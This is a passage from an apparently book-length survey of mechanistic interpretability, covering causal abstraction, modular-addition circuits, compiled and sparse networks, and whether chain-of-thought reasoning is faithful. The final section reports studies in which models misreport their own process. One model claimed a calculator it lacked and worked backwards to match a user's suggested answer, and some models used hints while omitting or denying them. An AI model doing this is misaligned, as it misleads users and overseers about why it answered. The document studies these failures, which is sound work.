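Ablation and patching show that particular parts matter, but a mechanistic explanation must also describe how they work together. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test whether a whole network works like a simple algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to a separate group of neurons, and changing a variable has the same effect on the result as making the corresponding change to its neurons.

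Their main example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first and then add z. To find out whether the network does the same, researchers choose a group of neurons that might hold x + y and perform an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and save the state of the chosen neurons, which should hold 4 + 5 = 9.
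3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the state of those neurons with the saved one.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds the 9 from the second run to the 3 from the first and outputs 12.

An output of 12 would be striking, because neither input adds up to 12. But with these particular numbers, it would not show which two numbers the network had added. Each number in the second input is 3 more than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any pair raises the total by 6. An input of 4, 7, 9 is a better choice:

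| What the moved state holds | Output with 4, 5, 6 | Output with 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and his colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs.

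Even with a perfect result, the chosen neurons might hold 4 and 5 separately, before the network adds them. Moving both numbers into the first run would also produce 12, or 14 with the better input. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether they can move the 4 without the 5.

Unlike probes such as those in the Othello experiment, interchange interventions test whether information in a network affects its output. Geiger and colleagues describe a network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention would show that the information has no effect. Interchange interventions also provide more detail than importance scores, which give each part of the network a single number without showing what information it combines or passes on.

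The researchers then tried the method on a logic task. Given two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", a network had to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A symbolic program can solve the task by working out how the matching phrases are related and then combining the results step by step. A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and an older type of network 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the structure of the symbolic program, while the older network showed no sign of it. Training can therefore produce a network that resembles a symbolic algorithm in its answers and partly in its internal steps.

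A later paper with a similar title, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), develops the theory further and treats ablation and activation patching as special cases of it.

### Scoring a partial match

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output equals the algorithm's:

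accuracy = (number of matching outputs) / (number of interventions tested).

If the network gives the predicted sum in 870 of 1,000 tests, its accuracy is 87%. This score has to be compared with a baseline, because guessing would be right about 50% of the time on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this score to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. They trained it until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. They did not expect the model to store x + y in a few dedicated neurons, so they used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in a layer's activations that behave as x + y should when researchers swap the values along them between runs.

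Up to layer 4, they could move each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not added anything yet. By layer 11, it had added all three. In between, adding x and y first fitted the results better than the other two orders, but still only partly. The model processes text from left to right, so it can use x when it processes y, but not z, which comes later. This may be why that order fitted best.

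The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete sum got a perfect score at every layer, including the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. This is the side-by-side problem again: if researchers move all the relevant information about one input into a run on another, the output changes to the first input's total, whether or not the model has calculated that total yet. Pîslar and colleagues recognise that this hypothesis is trivial, and its result shows that a perfect score may be weak evidence for a hypothesis.

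To deal with the partial matches, they let different algorithms describe the model for different inputs. For example, "x + y first" might apply to some inputs, while others get no explanation of the intermediate steps. Researchers can then choose between a description that covers more inputs and one that is more accurate for the inputs it covers.

### More than 45,000 explanations of one small network

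In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network would pass the tests described so far. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to calculate "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be calculated from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

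The network was small enough for the researchers to search it very thoroughly in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, which are connected parts of a network that perform a task. They removed everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether what remained still calculated XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a simple logical step, such as "and" or "or". This produced 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

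They also started from the algorithms, taking two ways of calculating XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. So neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

Larger networks had more explanations. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

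These numbers may exaggerate the problem for real networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained a network on more logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell between one function and four, but did not fall significantly after that. Also, a circuit that can calculate XOR after researchers remove the rest of the network may not be the one that calculates it in the intact network. A stricter test would require evidence that the excluded neurons make no difference.

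But the problem may persist in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models could be different, but think that anyone who relies on this should show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

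The 45,543 interpretations assign different logical steps to the same arithmetic. Anyone can calculate what each neuron outputs for each input and what happens if its activation changes, so a claim such as "setting this neuron to 0 changes the answer" can be checked directly. But "this neuron computes 'or'" may be only one of many interpretations that fit the arithmetic.

### Mappings that work on untrained models

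Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more general problem. To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers need a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear mappings, which roughly means that each variable corresponds to certain directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and his colleagues proved that if mappings can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

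- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

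The proof covers the kind of intervention in the addition example, where each replacement value comes from running the system on some other input.

The adding network shows roughly why the theorem holds. Each layer's activations identify the input, so a complicated enough mapping can recover x, y and z from them. It can then calculate any value the algorithm uses, such as x + z, even if the network never calculates it. After an intervention on the algorithm, the mapping can set the activations to values that make the network output the required answer. Because the mapping can do the algorithm's calculations itself, we learn almost nothing about the network from the match.

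The theorem only shows that such mappings exist, so the researchers also tried to find some by training small neural networks to act as mappings. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With the most complicated mappings, an untrained network with random weights reached over 80% accuracy on this yes-or-no task.

Another task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names appears again and answers with the other one. The researchers tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but the researchers could also match the algorithm to the smaller ones. It matched untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. The theorem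 does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can perform the task.

For one proposed algorithm in the first task, even the complicated mappings scored only about 50%, which the researchers attribute to the mappings still not being powerful enough. In the language models, accuracy was low on names that had not appeared when the mapping was trained, apparently because the mapping had learned particular names rather than a general method. Researchers can therefore require mappings to work on new kinds of input. They can also use an untrained network as a control, because a mapping that works equally well on random weights has not revealed anything the network learned.

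Restricting mappings to linear ones also helps. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings became accurate at roughly the stage of training when the model learned the task, as we would expect if they reflected how the model does the task. But using only linear mappings means assuming that networks represent the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because linear mappings may miss part of what a network does, while unrestricted ones can find things that it does not do. They recommend deciding case by case. Linear mappings would not guarantee a unique explanation either, since the small XOR networks had many matches that involved only simple ranges of activations.

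### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, which is easier than identifying the algorithm itself. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two interpretations that look different may therefore be equivalent.

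The test creates variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, then compares the variants' internal activations. If variants of the first network resemble the second network about as often as they resemble the first, the two networks probably work in the same way, and the score is close to 1. If each network's variants always resemble their own original more closely than the other network, the score is close to 0.

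Sun and Toneva checked the test on networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two rely on counting. They built each algorithm directly into a network and made 100 variants of it. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Different sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. So the test separated the six algorithms and also showed that some were more alike than others.

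They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to a GPT-2 model. If a small model works the same way as a large one, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to both.

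This partly solves the uniqueness problem. It can group descriptions that differ only superficially, but it doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. To create the variants, researchers also have to know which components don't matter, and the XOR experiments suggest that there may be several equally good ways to decide this. The test also compares activations linearly, so it may miss nonlinear similarities.

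### Is it a defect to have several valid explanations?

 

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists explain both how a neuron fires and how its ion channels open and close, and the two explanations are compatible. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder may find one feature for dogs or, with different settings, separate features for several breeds. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge such divisions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. The best division may depend on whether someone wants to control a model's outputs or detect deception.

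This is a good defence of explanations at different levels of detail, but the XOR explanations don't differ in that way. Méloux and colleagues kept both the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed, so their explanations are rivals. They point out that physics has rival explanations too. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

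Whether the comparison with physics works depends on what the rival explanations predict. If two of them make the same predictions about every possible intervention on a network, they may differ only in how they describe it. If their predictions have matched only in the interventions tried so far, another experiment could distinguish them, just as the input 4, 7, 9 distinguishes three hypotheses that 4, 5, 6 cannot. It is normal in science for several hypotheses to survive the early tests, but it is a mistake to report one of them as the network's mechanism without looking for others.

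How much this matters also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Some critics of distributed alignment search argue that its interventions can activate pathways that are normally dormant, and so misrepresent how the network works. Its defenders reply that people can still use the explanations to predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change an output, but not for an applicant who wants to know what caused her refusal. An explanation can predict every decision and still get the causes wrong, as Lender A's rules would if they were used to explain Lender B's decisions.

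## Rebuilding parts of a neural network from understood components

When several explanations of a network fit the same experiments, researchers can test each one by trying to write working weights from it without training. Lillicrap and Kording suggested this test for whole networks. Attempts so far have covered only small parts of large networks or complete networks for very simple tasks.

### Curve detectors written by hand

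InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that classifies photographs. In one of its early layers, ten neurons respond to curves, each at a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that these neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. If we rotate an image that activates one of these neurons, that neuron gradually stops responding and the neuron for the next orientation starts.

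A curve detector gets most of its input from earlier neurons that detect lines and rougher curves. The connection from one such neuron is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. The large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve in the right places.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used this account to write the weights of an artificial curve circuit from scratch. Olah explains in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with the curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but many of its neurons are rotated copies of one another, so rotating the weights for one orientation gives most of the others.

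When the researchers showed both versions synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded much as the natural ones did, but they handled varied colours and textures less well. The natural circuit also has many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not know. Some may be leftovers from training, and others may help the natural neurons process real photographs.

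Building the artificial version, unlike making a copy, required someone to know what each group of neurons was for. But the artificial version shows only that the proposed method can detect curves, and the natural neurons might use a different method. Olah and colleagues therefore also rely on the natural weights, where they find the same method and see no sign of anything else that makes the neurons fire.

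Curves were also a favourable case. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. One of the harder neurons responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can interpret one by one.

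Later work has questioned whether the ten neurons are the right parts. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a method that finds small groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single neurons or features. One block covered every orientation of a curve. The original neurons left gaps between orientations. A sparse autoencoder filled most of those gaps but used a separate feature for each narrow range. In the block description, the network represents a curve's angle as a continuous quantity. The hand-written detectors still work, but someone who started from that continuous angle would probably divide the circuit differently.

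### Adding numbers on a circle

Angles are also central to the best-known attempt to explain a complete network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

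They concluded that the network uses trigonometry. If a and b are the inputs and p is the number at which the count starts again, the method is:

1. Turn each input into a point on a circle. For a, the coordinates are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where the frequency k is a whole number.
2. Combine the two points to get the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
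4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the right answer always gets the highest score. Suppose p is 5, k is 1, and the inputs are 3 and 4:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

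The method answers 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

With larger numbers, a single frequency scores the right answer barely higher than some wrong ones. The network for 113 mainly uses five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Suppose the right answer is 50. With k = 14 alone, 50 scores 1 and 58 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost one full turn of 113. If we add all five frequencies with equal weight, 50 scores 5 and 58 scores only 1.4.

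Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with formulas and by removing frequencies. In the table, a lower loss is better.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Formulas replace 433 of the 512 neurons | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A weighted sum of the five cosines replaces the final scores | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the five frequencies remain in the final scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
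| The ten directions for the five frequencies are missing | 5.27 |

The last figure is worse than guessing at random, so the network depends on these frequencies. The formula for the scores accounts for 95% of their variance and has a lower loss than the network. The remaining 5% therefore seems to hurt performance on the task, but it is still part of what the network does. The account does not explain it or give formulas for the other 79 neurons.

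The researchers also fitted the numbers in their formulas to the trained network, so they did not build it from scratch. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, credit Andrey Gromov with doing that for a simpler kind of network, using a solution in which each neuron handles a wave of one frequency.

Knowing the method helped Nanda and colleagues explain why the network soon got every training example right but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its performance suddenly improved. This delayed improvement is called grokking. They removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and measured the effect on the training examples. Early on, removing them made little difference because the network had memorised the answers. From about 1,400 passes, it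 mattered more and more, although performance on new pairs was still poor. The network was therefore learning the general method long before the sudden improvement, which came as it lost the memorised answers.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses two-layer networks to study why training produces these frequencies. It points to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training builds on whatever the random starting weights happen to favour. Such a detailed account of training is unusual. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues call the current understanding of deep learning "primitive" because people found most training methods by trial and error. They see complexity as the main obstacle, since researchers can record every weight and every change to it. The theory they expect would mostly predict overall statistics,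 so it might explain how networks learn without showing how to write a particular network by hand.

### Do all the networks add in the same way?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with p = 59 and argued that some used a different method, which they called the Pizza. They called the method above the Clock because it adds angles.

The Pizza method uses the point halfway between the two inputs on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, which is the other end of the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so the line gives the answer. The network must give the same answer for both ends of the line, which ReLU units can do easily because it only requires an absolute value. The Clock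 method requires multiplying the inputs' coordinates, which is harder for these units.

The weakness of the Pizza method is that opposite numbers meet in the middle. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the scores has an extra factor that reflects this:

score for c = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

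When p is 5 and k is 1, the extra factor is 0.81 for the inputs 3 and 4 but only 0.31 for 4 and 1. With the smaller factor, the right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin, so a small error elsewhere in the network is more likely to change the result. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the answers right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

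The main evidence came from a network with fixed attention, meaning it could not adjust how much weight to give each input. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores. But the Clock formula still accounted for about 75%, so a formula can fit fairly well even if it describes the wrong method.

Many networks fitted neither description. By the researchers' strict standard, only about 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

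McCracken and colleagues argue that the different methods are versions of one strategy. In Nanda's network, frequency 14 hardly distinguishes answers that are 8 apart, so it narrows the possibilities to a group such as 42, 50 and 58. Another frequency picks out a different group, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks' groups are only approximate, with gradual edges.

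This account explains why a network needs so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that, for 113 numbers, 12 randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score beats every other score by at least half its own value. For 226 numbers, 13 frequencies are enough. They also found the expected slow growth in the number of frequencies in several kinds of networks, with up to four layers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks, which process their inputs one at a time, also use only a few frequencies for this task.

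The general strategy leaves out how a network combines its two inputs, which is where the Clock and Pizza methods differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examine that step in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They compared 703 trained networks with fixed attention to 703 with ordinary attention and found the two groups almost indistinguishable. They also found that in two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, the values entering the first layer of neurons formed the disc of halfway points that the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

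The comparison of 703 networks is limited to networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that each neuron adds a wave for one input to a wave for the other. Zhong's measures, which depend on the final scores, do distinguish between the two published networks. Two networks could share a first step and still differ later.

Nanda and colleagues described their network as fully reverse engineered. If the later study is right, they misidentified an important step even though their replacement tests succeeded. The tests showed that the formulas gave nearly the right values, but not that the network calculated those values in the way the researchers described.

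### Compiling a program into a network

This problem does not arise when people start with the algorithm. In *Tracr* (2023), David Lindner and colleagues describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. One operation chooses earlier positions in the text and averages a value over them, as attention does. Others transform the value at each position, as the neurons can.

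Suppose a program has to report what fraction of the letters so far are x. It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks. For "x a x c", the marks are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the fraction is 0.5. In the compiled network, some weights produce the marks, and others average them by spreading attention equally over the letters so far. Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort lists and check whether brackets match.

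Here people have built an entire network from parts whose roles they know. It has the same kinds of parts as a trained transformer, so those parts alone cannot be what makes trained transformers hard to explain. But people had to know the algorithm before building the network, and nobody can write a RASP program that does everything a language model does.

Like Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, compiled networks are useful for checking interpretability methods, but a method that succeeds on them may fail on a trained network. The compiler gives every variable its own space, whereas trained networks seem to pack many concepts into the same units. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress compiled networks, some variables began to overlap.

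### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

Anyone who rebuilds part of a network has to decide how closely the replacement must match the original. Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher bound, or both.

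The networks had to find the largest number in a short list. Running a network on every possible list always proves its exact accuracy, and requires no understanding of how the network works. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are about 16.8 million lists to run.

A shorter proof can use the fact that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. If someone can show from the weights that a larger number always gets enough attention, and that the copying works for each number, they don't need to run the network on every list. Checking the numbers three at a time would cover about 262,000 combinations.

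Gross and colleagues tried 102 types of proof on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, but they usually guaranteed lower accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations guaranteed higher accuracy.

The main difficulty was that a trained network's weights differ slightly from the pattern in the explanation, and these differences have no obvious structure. A short proof cannot cover each difference separately, so it has to be valid for the worst way they could combine. Its guarantee can therefore be weak even when the explanation is almost right about every weight. For example, 10,000 differences of 0.001 add up to 10 if they all point in the same direction, but typically to only about 0.1 if their directions are random.

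In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues applied this approach to a Pizza network that performs modular addition. They concluded that each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of these areas approximates the total area, as in numerical integration. This explains a step that earlier accounts had described only by fitting formulas to it.

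### Replacing parts of a language model

Nobody can yet write a language model's weights by hand, so Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic tried replacing some of a model's parts with more readable ones in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's layers of neurons using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature can affect several later layers. The features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they replace the neurons' calculation instead of only describing its result.

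Substituting the transcoder for the neurons gives a replacement model that still relies on the original for attention. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original in about half of the cases tested. A surrogate model with such low fidelity would be a poor guide to an individual answer.

The researchers therefore add error terms when they study a particular prompt. If a layer's true output is 5 and the features supply 4.2, the error term supplies the missing 0.8. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms guarantee it no matter how little the features explain.

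An attribution graph shows how the active features, the words of the prompt and the error terms contribute to one another and to the answer. Researchers remove the weakest contributions and group similar features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues use these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a transcoder of 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

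Like the clock, the model's arithmetic involved modular addition. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the sum. Another group determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, which is modular addition with p = 10. Combining the two results gave 95.

These interventions on the original model are better evidence than the graphs alone, since a graph describes the replacement model. But Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, it took a person a few hours to understand the graph. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they do not explain why it attended to one word rather than another. If the important steps are in the attention or the error terms, the graph may leave them out.

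None of this meets the strict standard of building from known parts, because the transcoder's features come from training and people work out what they mean afterwards. Using a transcoder is closer to replacing unfamiliar parts of a machine with parts that are easier to inspect, and keeping a list of where the new machine behaves differently.

### Training a network to be easier to take apart

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed how language models were trained on computer code, forcing almost all the weights to be zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without losing its ability to do the task.

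One task was to close a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The remaining circuit is small enough to describe in words. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. Later, attention finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. A programmer could write the same steps in RASP. The circuit could do the task alone, and removing it left the network unable to do so.

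Understanding a circuit also helped the researchers predict mistakes. Another circuit computed how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the earlier text, much as the compiled program averages its marks for x. An average falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of brackets stays the same. So the researchers predicted that a long enough list would cause errors, and it did.

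On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that performed the tasks equally well. However, sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny for a language model. The circuits cover only the chosen tasks, so most of what even these small models do remains unexplained.

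A sparse model and an ordinary model may learn different methods for the same task, so the sparse model's circuits may not explain how the ordinary one does it. To connect them, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with additional parts that translate activations between the two. They could then change a concept in the sparse model and carry the change over to the ordinary one. They describe these results as preliminary.

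## Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answers

Language models often supply explanations that anyone can read without special tools. Before answering, a model may write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, which many people take as a record of how it reached the answer. Given a lender's policy and an applicant's file, a model might write that the applicant has no guarantor and has missed a payment, so the lender should refuse her. These steps look like the trace of a rule program, although a neural network generated them.

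A rule engine's trace, such as the one behind MYCIN's answers, records the steps the engine executed. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and its network runs again on the question and everything written so far before each new word. When it produces the answer, it may use the sentence about the missed payment, or it may bypass that sentence and use the applicant's file directly.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that could not occur in a rule engine's trace. A model calculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later, it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter, without mentioning the mistake. If the other sides are 5 and 12, a program that had stored 16 would have answered 33 instead of 30. The 13 must have come from a calculation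 that the text leaves out.

Faithfulness is how accurately a stated explanation reports what produced the output. Barez and colleagues count written reasoning as faithful only if its steps are sound, affect the answer, and include all the relevant causes. Soundness seems unnecessary for faithfulness, because a model could reach a wrong answer through a fallacy that its written reasoning describes accurately. The other two requirements are harder to dispute, and researchers can test both by intervening.

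### Carrying the 1

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit in parallel. They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the attribution graph for the answer showed the same parallel routes as before.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas its method of adding developed because it produced correct sums. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* gives further evidence that language models add in parallel. It describes a model that adds 6 and 8 by simultaneously working out the remainders when the sum is divided by several numbers, such as 0 for division by 2 and 4 for division by 5, and then combining them.

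The model wrote its account of carrying the 1 after it had answered, so the account could not have helped to produce the answer. Reasoning that comes before the answer at least has a chance to affect it. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of this kind:

- The model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it using the square root of 64, in agreement with its text.
- It needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it did not have one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.
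- It needed the same cosine, which it would then multiply by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5.

In the last example, suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model's reasoning arrived at the new number. In the square-root problem, it kept getting 8 whatever the user suggested. Each line of the cosine text leads to the next, so a reader who checked only whether 5 × 0.8 is 4 would find nothing wrong. The researchers chose these examples knowing roughly what to look for, so the examples show that both kinds of reasoning occur but not how often.

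### Hints that the text leaves out

To estimate how often a model's written reasoning mentions what caused its answer, researchers usually ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint was a but-for cause of that answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

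The test goes back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues. According to Barez and colleagues, one hint in that paper was to put the correct option in the same position in every example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

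Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added hints, such as a suggested answer, to the questions. According to Barez and colleagues, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models denied seeing any hints while using them.

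These rates vary greatly between studies. James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's rate is 74.8%. That study tested 12 models, which disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

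The scoring method also affects the disclosure rate. In *Lie to Me*, a language model judged whether each text acknowledged the hint. A second scoring method raised the average rate to 82.6% and changed the ranking of the models. OLMo-3-7B rose from 56.9% to 80.2%, while the larger OLMo-3.1-32B fell from 81.0% to 71.9%. Because a disclosure rate depends on the hints and the scoring method as well as the model, one study's figure is a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere. But in every study, the written reasoning left out a cause of many answers.

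### Editing the reasoning

The hint test changes the question, but researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a language model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the model's reasoning short at different points, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

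One question was about the imaginary Huhulians, 30% of whom own a television. Of those who do, 24% own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it went on to calculate 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

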